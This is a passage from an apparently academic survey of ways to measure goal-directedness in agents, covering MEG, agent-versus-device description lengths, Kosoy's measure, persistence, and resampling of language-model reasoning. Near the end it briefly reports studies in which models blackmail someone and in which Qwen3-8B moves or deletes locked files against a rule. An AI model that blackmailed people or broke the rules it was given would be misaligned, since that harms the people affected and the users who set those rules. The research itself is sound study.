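As expected, both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise in the true-reward column at the end. The gap between the columns is more surprising. In the second experiment, a fully optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 against its true reward, so acting randomly a tenth of the time seems to remove more than nine tenths of the score. This is probably because of the kind of mistake these policies make. MEG's model agent makes minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, whereas a random action near the cliff is as likely to be disastrous as harmless. Making the disasters plausible requires a low β, but the model then predicts aimless moves everywhere else.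 The neural network can avoid this by finding a utility function that penalises the cliff less. The score against a known goal therefore depends on both how many errors the agent makes and whether they resemble the model's.

The second experiment kept the policies optimal but made the goal easier, by extending it from one square to two, three and four.

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, unknown utility |
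|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

When MEG is measured against the true reward, it is generally lower for easier goals, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. To see why easier goals tend to score lower, suppose a mouse faces four doors and always takes the first. If only that door has cheese behind it, wanting cheese predicts the choice exactly, and MEG is ln 4 = 1.39. If two doors have cheese, the model gives each an equal probability, and MEG is 0.69. With three it is 0.29, and with four it is zero. The mouse behaves the same way each time, but the more doors have cheese, the weaker the evidence that it was aiming for cheese.

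The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the route better than the true reward does, just as "wants the first door" predicts the mouse better than "wants cheese". If the network can represent the true reward, the unknown-utility score in the first row should be at least the true reward's score of 37.8, since the definition takes the highest score in the class. The average is only 34.3 because the search didn't find the best function.

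### One β for the whole episode

MEG adds up the gains from all decisions, but it uses the same β for every one of them. Take the mouse in the corridor that took six steps towards the cheese and then wandered for six, and suppose each step towards the cheese is worth +1 and each step away −1. The best fit for the first six steps alone is an infinite β, and for the last six it is zero. The best single value for the whole walk is 0.55, which gives every step a three-in-four chance of being towards the cheese and yields the same 1.57 nats as the earlier calculation. That probability matches neither half of the walk. Fitting β separately to parts of an episode would be a different measure.

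Even with a constant β, the model's choices are easier to predict at some steps than at others. With β at 0.69, the model makes the better of two choices 80 per cent of the time if they differ in value by 2, but only 53 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.2. A single β can therefore perfectly fit a mouse that moves decisively only when much is at stake. So a change from purposeful to random-looking steps is not enough to show that goal-directedness has changed, because the later choices may have mattered less.

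### What the score depends on

The choice of variables can make a MEG score very high or very low. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If a system pursues something that the chosen variables leave out, its score is misleadingly low. The score can also change when a researcher replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, and the system may still have one.

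Because MEG covers only the situations a policy reaches, two policies that are identical except for their first move may get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the grid. The score is therefore a limited measure of a system's character, because a small change in starting conditions could change the score just as much without any change in the system.

To compute the score, a researcher must be able to run other policies in the same environment, not just record the system, because the soft values depend on what would have happened after actions the system didn't take. Running other policies is easy in a grid but hard for a recommender with human users. MacDermott and colleagues, who ran their experiments on a laptop, also warn that the computation may be intractable when there are very many possible states.

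### Larger systems

MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They hoped to apply it next inside neural networks, by letting the candidate utility functions take a network's internal activity as input. No published study appears to have done this, or to have computed MEG for a large language model.

Researchers studying larger systems have chosen other measures. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) argue that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings. They propose comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, such as solving for a random reward function and picking actions at random. A classifier trained on examples of both estimates the ratio of the two likelihoods. For language models, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics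 problems. Some versions learned from every token of the text and others from a single random token, as a stand-in for rewards that come rarely and require foresight. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could still tell the two apart after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. This method takes much less computation than MEG, but it detects how a model was trained, and it assumes that learning from one token makes a model more goal-directed.

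Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but score their grid-walking language model by the share of its moves that are optimal and by how far its choices diverge from an optimal policy's. These scores improve on smaller and more open grids, whereas MEG against a known reward generally fell when the goal became easier to reach. They also ran into a practical problem for any measure that needs π(a | s). A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but after this one had reasoned about its move, the probability of the move it chose was close to 1, even when another run would have produced a different move. They had to estimate the policy by running the model ten times on each grid and counting its moves.

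## Goal-directedness as a degree: whether a goal gives the shorter description

MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, but a system can be much more predictable than that without pursuing a goal, like a toy car that turns right whenever it meets a wall. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) uses a stricter comparison, between a description of the system as an agent, which names what it is trying to achieve, and a description of it as a device, which gives a direct rule from inputs to outputs. On this view, a system is agent-like to the extent that "it pursues goal G" describes its behaviour more briefly than such a rule does.

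They illustrate the idea with three cases from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the shorter description. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. For the third case, a game-playing computer, they use the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Kenton and colleagues' test, by contrast, would generally not count such a trained network as an agent by itself.

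### From predictions to code lengths

Suppose someone wants to send a colleague a record of the mouse's walk, and both have the same rule for predicting each step. A good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a step that the rule gave probability p, so expected steps take fewer bits than surprising ones. In nats, the length of the whole message is the negative log-likelihood. This is why *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) treats prediction and compression as essentially equivalent.

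The colleague also needs the rule, so the minimum description length principle adds the length of the rule to the length of the data as described using that rule. If the rule lists the mouse's twelve steps, the data need no further description, but the rule is as long as a plain record of the walk.

The rule "three steps in four go towards the cheese" shortens the record from 8.32 nats under coin-tossing to 6.75, but the colleague doesn't know that proportion beforehand. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over all error rates from 0 to 1. This gives the walk a probability of 1 in 2,860, or 7.96 nats, which removes most of the gain over coin-tossing.

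Describing the mouse as a device that ignores its surroundings and steps right with some unknown fixed probability also takes exactly 7.96 nats, so the corridor gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants the cheese or just has a habit of going right. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection to the compression approach, which is that no description of a single choice between two options can be shorter than the choice itself. To tell the two kinds of mouse apart, an observer needs a longer path on which reaching the cheese requires different moves in different places.

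### The two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues built such a setting, a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path that the experimenter chooses, and the observer has to judge the triangle from its moves.

The devices respond to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts, and assigning one move to each gives about 280 trillion possible rules. Orseau and colleagues average over all of these, including noisy versions, and call the result a mixture. In effect, the mixture learns the rule as the triangle moves. The first time a context comes up, each move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move there every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A small loop in open space involves only four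 contexts, so describing 25 steps of it takes about 18 nats.

To model the agents, the observer works out the best moves towards each balloon from every square. The model agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining moves at random. A disastrous mistake is therefore as likely as a harmless one, unlike in MEG. The agent mixture averages over ε and the four balloons.

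The observer starts by giving agents and devices a probability of one half each. If M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures give to the actual moves, Bayes' rule yields:

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Each nat by which one description is shorter multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.72, so a difference of seven nats gives odds of about 1,100 to 1.

### Five trajectories

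| Behaviour | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by 19.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Turning at walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, by 25.5 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by 2.5 |

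The results mostly match intuition. The triangle on the slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the description of it as an agent is still shorter, because the blue balloon is hard to reach at all.

A high posterior probability doesn't mean that the winning description is any good, as the random moves show. Giving the four possible moves equal probability takes ln 4 = 1.39 nats per move, or 138.6 for 100 moves, which is less than either mixture takes. But the posterior probability of a device is still 92 per cent, because the probabilities for agent and device must add up to 1.

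The wall-turning case is less conclusive than it looks, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the agent mixture. Orseau and colleagues note that people may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but say this impression fades once one sees the simple rule behind it. The 45.6 nats show that wanting a balloon explains this path badly, but they don't measure how well wanting to avoid walls would explain it.

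Xu and Rivera point out that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids. They draw reward functions at random instead of using a hand-picked list of goals. In environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for their classifier was whether a policy stays put, which goal-directed policies did less often. But their ratio compares goal-directedness with random choice, so it doesn't address the toy car.

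Kenton and colleagues also object that compression is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal, like the rock in the pipe. The rock is a weak example, since "always stays the same" is about as short as a device description can be. The method would wrongly count a system as an agent if it reached a goal by luck through a long and complicated series of moves, but such luck becomes less likely with every move.

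### When the goal changes halfway

In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. If the agent must have a single goal throughout, a long stretch of the path looks like mistakes whichever balloon the observer picks. The agent description then takes 92.1 nats and the device description 64.5, so the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description shrank to 30.3 nats, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

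They allowed for the change with a switching prior. After step t, the model agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one from the four. This adds little to the description length for an agent that never changes its goal. The probabilities of keeping the goal are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product shrinks so slowly that the description is at most 3.9 nats longer after 50 steps. For the other five trajectories, the results with and without switching were similar, so allowing change does not make everything look like an agent.

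An actual change of goal adds more to the description. At step 20, encoding the switch takes ln 21 nats and naming the new goal takes ln 4, for a total of 4.4 nats. A correctly predicted move saves at most 1.39 nats compared with guessing, so the new goal must explain at least four moves before including the switch shortens the description. An agent that changed goals every two or three steps would look random.

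The observer's estimate of the current goal also lags behind the triangle's path. Between steps 3 and 19, the observer considers the magenta balloon unlikely but does not settle on another. After the triangle turns away, the observer settles on the green balloon only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

This is good evidence that assuming a fixed goal can make purposeful behaviour look mechanical. It is weaker evidence that goal-directedness itself varies within an episode. The model keeps ε constant and attributes the whole path to either an agent or a device, so it cannot represent a mouse that pursues cheese for a while and then pursues nothing. The comparison also let agents change their goal but did not let devices change their rule, which may explain part of the agents' advantage.

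The same calculation can be applied to the mouse in the corridor. If its error rate may change once, at any of the eleven points between steps, describing the walk takes 7.84 nats, compared with 7.96 for a constant error rate. The difference of 0.12 nats is much too small to show whether the mouse gave up halfway.

### Confidence is not a degree

The posterior probability measures how sure the observer should be that the system is an agent, not how goal-directed it is. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the agent description gained 0.17 nats per step on average. If the gain had been steady, the posterior would have been 0.85 after 10 steps, 0.995 after 30 and 0.99999 at the end, although the triangle behaved the same way throughout. Any system for which the agent description keeps gaining, however slowly, ends up with a posterior close to 1.

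The posterior also ranks the slow route as more agent-like than the straight one, with a lead of 11.5 nats against 6.9. Dividing by the number of steps reverses the order if the straight route took fewer than 40 steps. Nats per step is therefore a better candidate for measuring degree. It can also be computed for part of a path, because the logarithms for single steps add up to the total.

But the rate depends on what information the devices can use. Suppose a device's rule could also use the triangle's position, and the triangle walked the same route to the balloon a thousand times. The device mixture would soon learn which move to expect on each square and would predict as well as the agent mixture. The agent mixture's lead would then stop growing, so its average per step would fall towards zero even though the triangle had not changed. Nats per step is therefore a usable measure of degree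 only for a stated class of devices and runs of similar length.

### The description language

To avoid choosing a class of devices by hand, one could include every rule that a computer can follow. Solomonoff's universal prior does this by giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with this option. One of the programs is an interpreter that computes what an agent with a given goal would do, so any agent can be written as a device made up of the interpreter plus the goal. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the agent description can never be more than about 693 nats shorter than the device description, however long or elaborate the behaviour. In a programming language that has the interpreter as a built-in command, it can hardly be shorter at all.

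A possible remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so the interpreter receives a large penalty. But planning in the agent description is still not penalised, so almost everything that can be written as an agent now counts as one. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal, though they give no argument that double is the right amount. They also mention priors that reflect the observer's knowledge and computing power, in keeping with their subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency".

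Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a system's internal states can be mapped to beliefs that change as a rational agent's would, and whether its actions fit those beliefs and some goal. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) This approach doesn't compare descriptions, so it doesn't need to measure their lengths, but it also doesn't give a degree of goal-directedness. It doesn't identify a single interpretation either, since, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes of this line of research, there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

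### Oesterheld: the preferences of a physical structure

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already applied Bayes' rule to goals, for a different purpose. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy the preferences of all beings, so they need to know which things in a physical world have preferences. Oesterheld's worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, and a "structure" is any pattern on a finite set of cells. The degree to which a structure has a utility function u as its goal is:

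P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. If many other structures would serve u equally well, each gets only a small share of the probability. When u is entropy, for example, P(structure | u) is low because nearly any other structure would also increase entropy. P(u) is lower for complicated functions, which penalises those tailored to fit the structure.

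Oesterheld doesn't use a separate class of devices. A rock would get a high probability for a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value. The formula applies to a structure at a particular time step, so it can assign different goals to the same animal at noon and at one o'clock. However, it is applied to the animal's physical makeup at that moment rather than to its behaviour over a period of time.

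Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody can compute the result, even for a cellular automaton, and that both priors are ultimately subjective. Working out what a rational chooser would do also seems to require deciding which theory of rational choice is right. The proposal therefore shows how a degree of goal-directedness could be defined for each moment, but offers no examples to test the definition on.

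### Kosoy: how many bits serve the goal

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy measures the length of the policy itself instead of a record of behaviour. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy defines the agency of a policy π as:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. U is a candidate utility function, and M fixes the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that score at least as high on U as π does, given those beliefs. The observer is looking for a goal that is short to state but that only long programs can pursue as well as π does.

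Under this definition, contrived goals do not raise a policy's score. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does is about as long as π, so the difference is roughly zero. Up to a constant, g cannot exceed the length of the policy, so a rock, whose policy is very short, scores close to zero. Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language shifts the score by at most a constant, which matters little for very high scores but could matter a great deal for low ones.

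A commenter on the post objected that some very capable agents would get low scores, because a program that searches for the best action can be short. In Go, for example, a program that tries every possible continuation would play perfectly. It would take impractically long to run, but it needs few lines beyond the rules of the game. The simplest policy that plays as well as AlphaGo's network is therefore short, so the network gets a very low score for the goal of winning. This is the interpreter problem again. Kosoy replied that the objection is important, that the measure is only a toy model for this reason, and that a realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length.

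It is also uncertain whether a high score identifies the goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts that agency comes in degrees but thinks it still lacks a mathematical definition. Levine also says that nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. Kosoy's preference for short descriptions is one such assumption. Kosoy conjectured that this preference would determine an ideal agent's utility function almost uniquely if the agent's beliefs were known, then conceded that the conjecture was false as stated. The utility assigned to events after an action the agent never takes can change while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

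Kosoy gives one number to a whole policy, but the goal can still change over time. The utility function scores complete histories, so it can encode "the magenta balloon until step 20, then the green one" if the extra bits are worth it. Kosoy answers the objection that human preferences vary over time by saying that the theory may need extending, or that a person's successive selves may cooperate well enough to act as one agent. Kosoy prefers to work out the single-agent model first and abandon it only where it clearly fails. The simplest version of that model, with one fixed balloon as the goal, fails by 62 nats in the small case of the triangle that changed balloons.

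## Goal-directedness as a quantity that changes from step to step

The switching prior lets a model agent change its goal, but the agent makes mistakes at the same rate whichever goal it has. A step-by-step measure gives a value at each decision or over a short stretch of decisions, so it also allows for changes in how strongly the agent pursues a goal.

The simplest argument for such a measure is that averages hide changes that matter for predicting the next step. In the corridor, the steady, slightly careless mouse will next move towards the cheese with probability 0.75, but the mouse that gave up halfway will do so with probability 0.5.

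### Guidance while an action is under way

Another argument comes from the philosophy of action. Many philosophers have held that a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires caused it. Donald Davidson, who held this view, described a problem case for it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right belief and desire caused the movement, but the climber did not let go on purpose. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci points out that such cases trouble us because the person has lost control.

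In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt proposed asking whether the person guides the movements "as they occur". He argued that a theory that mentions only earlier causes allows that someone "loses all connection with the movements of his body" just as the action begins (quoted in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*). On his account, behaviour is purposive when something would correct it if outside forces pushed it off course, and the agent guides it when the agent does the correcting. Guidance doesn't require deliberation. In Frankfurt's example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. A mouse can therefore guide its steps too, and it can stop guiding them halfway down the corridor, whatever made it set out.

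Frankfurt gives a reason to look at each moment of an episode, but no scale for measuring goal-directedness. One of his examples also shows why measurement will be difficult. A driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he would intervene if necessary. On a straight road, a driver who had fallen asleep could leave the same record. Guidance at a given moment depends partly on what the agent would do if something went wrong, and a log of its movements may not show that.

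### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turn the idea of correction into two numbers. Their measure of persistence is:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move would go towards the goal. In an open corridor R is 0.5, but on a grid it depends on the animal's position. If only one of four possible moves leads closer to the goal, R is 0.25. An animal that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1. The researcher doesn't need to identify any disturbances, because each move is judged by whether it heads for the goal from the animal's current position.

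In one test of this measure, a person slid a finger along the lines of a grid on a metal plate, looking for a hidden heat source. Over 40 runs, 89 of the 136 moves that started one to two units from the source went closer to it. That is 65 per cent, compared with 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. At eight to nine units, 19 of 38 moves went closer and persistence was 0.09. On average, the person first felt the heat about four units away, so the higher persistence near the source probably reflects better information rather than a stronger wish to find it.

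Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line relating path length to starting distance. If an animal always goes straight to the goal, each extra unit of distance adds one unit of path, so S and Q are both 1. The person needed 5.67 extra steps for each extra unit of distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.18. *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finish line, but the bacteria's persistence was only about 0.04. Lee and McShea warn against ranking the two species on these figures because the experiments were so different.

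Plasticity cannot be measured step by step, because it needs complete runs from several distances, but persistence can be computed for any batch of moves. Lee and McShea batch moves by distance from the goal, not by time, and assume that the animal's propensities stay the same. One of their own thought experiments breaks this assumption by imagining a person who mostly makes small random moves but occasionally remembers the goal and heads straight for it. Her average persistence is low, which describes neither kind of movement. They suggest that "stick-to-it-iveness", the consistency of persistence over time, might be a further component of goal-directedness, but they don't measure it.

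Small batches of moves also give unreliable results. In the heat experiment, the band furthest from the source contained only two moves, both towards it, so persistence there was 1.00, the maximum. Detecting a weak tendency takes far more data. A persistence of 0.04 means that 52 moves in 100 go up the gradient, and an experimenter needs about 4,900 moves to distinguish that from 50 in 100 by the usual statistical standards. The bacterial data have one move every half second, so a single bacterium would have to swim for about 41 minutes. Lee and McShea instead pooled moves from many bacteria, which gave them more than 20,000 in nearly every band.

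### When a change is worth describing

One way to decide whether an episode contains enough evidence of a change is to use description length. Suppose the mouse makes 20 choices between left and right. The first ten all go towards the cheese, and the last ten split evenly. A single rate of three in four towards the cheese fits the whole episode 2.6 nats better than coin-tossing. Separate rates for the two halves fit it 6.9 nats better than coin-tossing, with all of the gain coming from the first half. Splitting the episode therefore improves the fit by 4.3 nats.

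The description with two rates must also specify where the change happened and what the second rate is. The change could be at any of the 19 points between choices or nowhere, and naming one of 20 possibilities takes ln 20 = 3.0 nats. For the second rate, a common rule adds ½ ln n nats for each fitted number, where n is the number of observations, because n observations determine a rate only to within about 1/√n and further digits would be wasted. Here that is ½ ln 20 = 1.5 nats. The two additions total 4.5 nats, slightly more than the gain, so the description with one rate is shorter.

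With 40 choices split in the same way, the gain doubles to 8.6 nats while the extra length needed to describe the change rises only to 5.5, so including the change now shortens the total description. The break-even point is about 22 choices. The result for 20 choices is close enough to depend on how description length is counted. If the length for each rate were based only on the ten choices it describes, the second rate would add 0.8 nats instead of 1.5, and the split would be just worth including.

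This mouse went from perfect to random, which is the easiest kind of change to detect. If its share of steps towards the cheese had fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, the same calculation would require more than 250 choices. Many episodes are much shorter. In the grid experiments in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model made about 16 decisions per episode. A researcher would need more evidence than the moves themselves to detect a modest change in one such episode.

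### From one action to a set of probabilities

A single decision is the shortest period over which goal-directedness could be measured, but one observed action is useless as evidence of how goal-directed the agent was, because some goal always predicts it perfectly. Fixing the goal in advance doesn't help much, since a mouse that chooses between two directions by tossing a coin still steps towards the cheese half the time.

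A value for one moment must therefore be calculated from the probabilities of all the actions the agent could have taken. If the mouse would go to the cheese with probability 0.8, MEG for that decision is 0.19 nats whichever way the mouse goes. That probability is hard to determine.

The most direct way to measure goal-directedness at a given step is to return the agent to the same state many times and count how often it takes each action. A researcher can do this with a program by restarting it from a saved state, but not with a mouse. The researcher can also test a case like Frankfurt's coasting driver by restarting the episode at step seven, pushing the agent off course, and seeing whether it corrects itself.

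A precise estimate takes many reruns, however. If eight of ten reruns go to the cheese, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.94, so MEG could be anywhere from 0 to 0.47 nats. If 80 of 100 do, MEG could still be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.30 nats. Even that much precision at every step of a 16-decision episode would take 1,600 reruns.

Arghal and colleagues managed with ten runs per grid by combining all the moves their model made on the same square. Squares that few runs reached still had little data. Combining moves also assumes that the model would act the same way on a square at step three as at step fifteen, so it would hide the changes that a step-by-step measure is supposed to find.

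### Resampling a model that reasons first

Arghal and colleagues found that a language model's action is nearly fixed by the time it has written out its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues studied this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which had to fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal square. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose one of the four moves. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a random choice, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through.

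A step-by-step measure needs the probability that the model would make the move. To estimate it, a researcher has to go back to the point before the reasoning began, have the model reason afresh many times, and count how often it makes the move. These figures don't give that probability, because the late ones reflect where one particular piece of reasoning led and the early ones show what the model does when its thinking is cut short.

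Interventions confirm that the reasoning has a large effect on the action. Okcu and colleagues gave the model the situation from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual situation. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found a similar effect in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a task where a model has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. When they supplied reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

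Sampling would take much less compute with the reasoning switched off, but we would be measuring a different policy. In Mouseli and Moayedi's task, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, targeted a locked file in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it answered directly, and in about 2 per cent when it reasoned.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to explain what a model does. They keep the text up to a chosen sentence, generate the rest again, and look at the distribution of outcomes. In scenarios where models blackmail someone, they regenerated the rest 100 times for each sentence. Applied to goal-directedness, the method could show where in the reasoning a model starts to pursue a goal, though each additional sentence tested requires more computation.

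How far back should the resampling go? An agent often works through many turns, and its earlier reasoning may still be in front of it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took successful episodes from science and shopping tasks and deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn, leaving the original actions and results in place. They then generated four new actions at each later turn. Some early reasoning was enough to recover only the next action, while other reasoning supported actions several turns later. (Since the original actions were still visible, the model may sometimes have been continuing a pattern instead of following an old plan.)

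Suppose a model decides at turn one, more or less by chance, to search the left side of a grid for five turns. If a researcher regenerates only turn four, the old plan stays in place and the model goes left nearly every time. If the researcher regenerates everything from turn one, the model goes right in about half the runs. Both results are correct. The first measures how firmly the model is pursuing its current plan, and the second measures how strongly the task led it to that plan.

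Old reasoning does not always matter this much. In Mouseli and Moayedi's eight-turn episodes, keeping it made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's violations if the model also reasoned at each turn. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping it cut violations from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent. Old notes can also mislead a model that doesn't reason afresh. When a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 of 75 when the notes were removed. A researcher who sampled only the model's actions might think it had stopped trying to follow the rule, when it was relying on an outdated note.

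### Sliding windows and lost value

A researcher who has only a recording can use a sliding window, scoring steps 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on. Neighbouring steps substitute for reruns of the same step, so this works only if the agent's tendencies are roughly constant within the window. It also blurs sudden changes. If the mouse gives up after step ten, the score from a ten-step window declines over ten window positions.

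Short windows also make aimless behaviour look purposeful. For a mouse that tosses a fair coin at every step, fitting a new rate to each five-step window gives an average gain of 0.58 nats, or 0.12 per step. A mouse that goes to the cheese nearly three times in four has the same long-run score per step. Researchers can correct for this average bias, but the scores of individual windows will still vary a lot.

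Sliding windows and persistence both underrate sensible routes if they count a move as good only when it reduces the distance to the goal. Such routes often lead away from the goal for a while, as when a mouse has to go round a wall. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) gives an idea of how common this is in recordings of human activity, using distances in a video model's internal representation rather than physical distances. Of 2,000 sequences, 51 per cent moved steadily closer to the goal over four steps, but only three did over eight steps.

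Scoring each action by the value it loses avoids this problem. Okcu and colleagues define the regret of action a in state s as:

ρ(s, a) = max over a′ of g(s, a′) − g(s, a)

Here g(s, a) is the value of the situation that the action leads to. A detour round a wall has zero regret if it is the best route. Regret also depends on the stakes, so a careless choice between two nearly equal routes has almost no regret.

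Regret can be computed from one action, but a correct choice made by coin toss also has zero regret, so this method requires probabilities too. Suppose the mouse loses 2 units of value if it takes the wrong turn, and it takes the correct one with probability 0.8. Its expected loss is 0.4, compared with 1 for a mouse that chooses at random, so it avoids 60 per cent of the random mouse's loss. Lee and McShea's formula gives the same 0.6 if 0.8 replaces G/N. The two measures differ when there are more than two options or when some mistakes are worse than others.

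In a grid with a known goal, a planning program can compute the values. Okcu and colleagues instead inferred them from the model's own choices, because they wanted to know what the model preferred. They also decoded the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, which let them split the expected regret into two parts: the value lost because the model did not take the best action given its belief, and the value it could have gained by knowing its position for certain. Across 3,194 decisions, the first part fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, while the second rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The model's actions thus fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs had become vaguer.

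This split is useful because it separates poor information from poor pursuit of the goal, which persistence cannot do. But the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of held-out actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Any errors in the inferred values can be mistaken for errors by the agent. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so part of the fall from 0.47 to 0.27 could come from a change in the values used to measure the agent.

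### Can a disposition have a value at an instant?

Some writers would object to all these methods on the grounds that goal-directedness doesn't exist at a single step but is a disposition that shows only over a stretch of time. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that we infer agency from patterns of behaviour across time. Ferreira regards agency as a matter of degree but takes the "behavioral episode" as the unit of analysis, not the isolated action. An episode can include waiting and deliberately doing nothing. A cat that sits motionless by a mousehole is hunting, though no single moment of sitting still reveals it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise calls agency "a temporal achievement of living organization". It treats goal-directedness as a separate property, a bias towards keeping the organism viable, but maintaining viability also takes time.

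One reply is that speed also takes time to measure, yet a car still has a speed at noon. That speed is the value its average speed approaches over shorter and shorter intervals around noon. Dispositions work in a similar way. A glass is fragile at noon even if nobody ever drops it, and Frankfurt's driver is ready to brake throughout the descent. A property can therefore belong to a single moment even if evidence of it builds up over time.

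The reply succeeds on that point, but the comparison with speed fails when the interval shrinks. Suppose the wandering mouse alternates between steps towards the cheese and steps away from it. Fitting a rate to ten of its steps gives a gain of 0 nats per step. Fitting one to five steps, where the first and last are towards the cheese, gives 0.02. Three such steps give 0.06, and a single step gives 0.69, the highest possible score. As the interval shrinks, the car's average speed approaches its true speed, but the mouse's score moves away from the right answer and ends at a number that every mouse would get.

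Probabilities avoid this problem, because the mouse can have a definite probability of going right at step seven. But that probability doesn't show whether the mouse is after the cheese or just has a habit of turning right. To find out, the researcher would have to restart the mouse from step seven with the cheese on the other side, or push it off course and give it several steps to recover. The goal-directedness value at step seven then summarises many possible short episodes starting there.

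This answers part of the objection. An episode can have different values at different steps, since the possible continuations from step seven may differ from those from step two. The cat by the mousehole also gets a high score, because it would pounce in the continuations where a mouse appears. However, each continuation has to last long enough for a correction or a pounce to happen. Unlike a car's speed, which is defined by letting the time interval shrink to zero, a step-by-step measure of goal-directedness always depends on how far ahead the researcher looks. Two researchers can therefore get different values for the same step unless they agree on a horizon.

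## The view that no observer-independent measure exists

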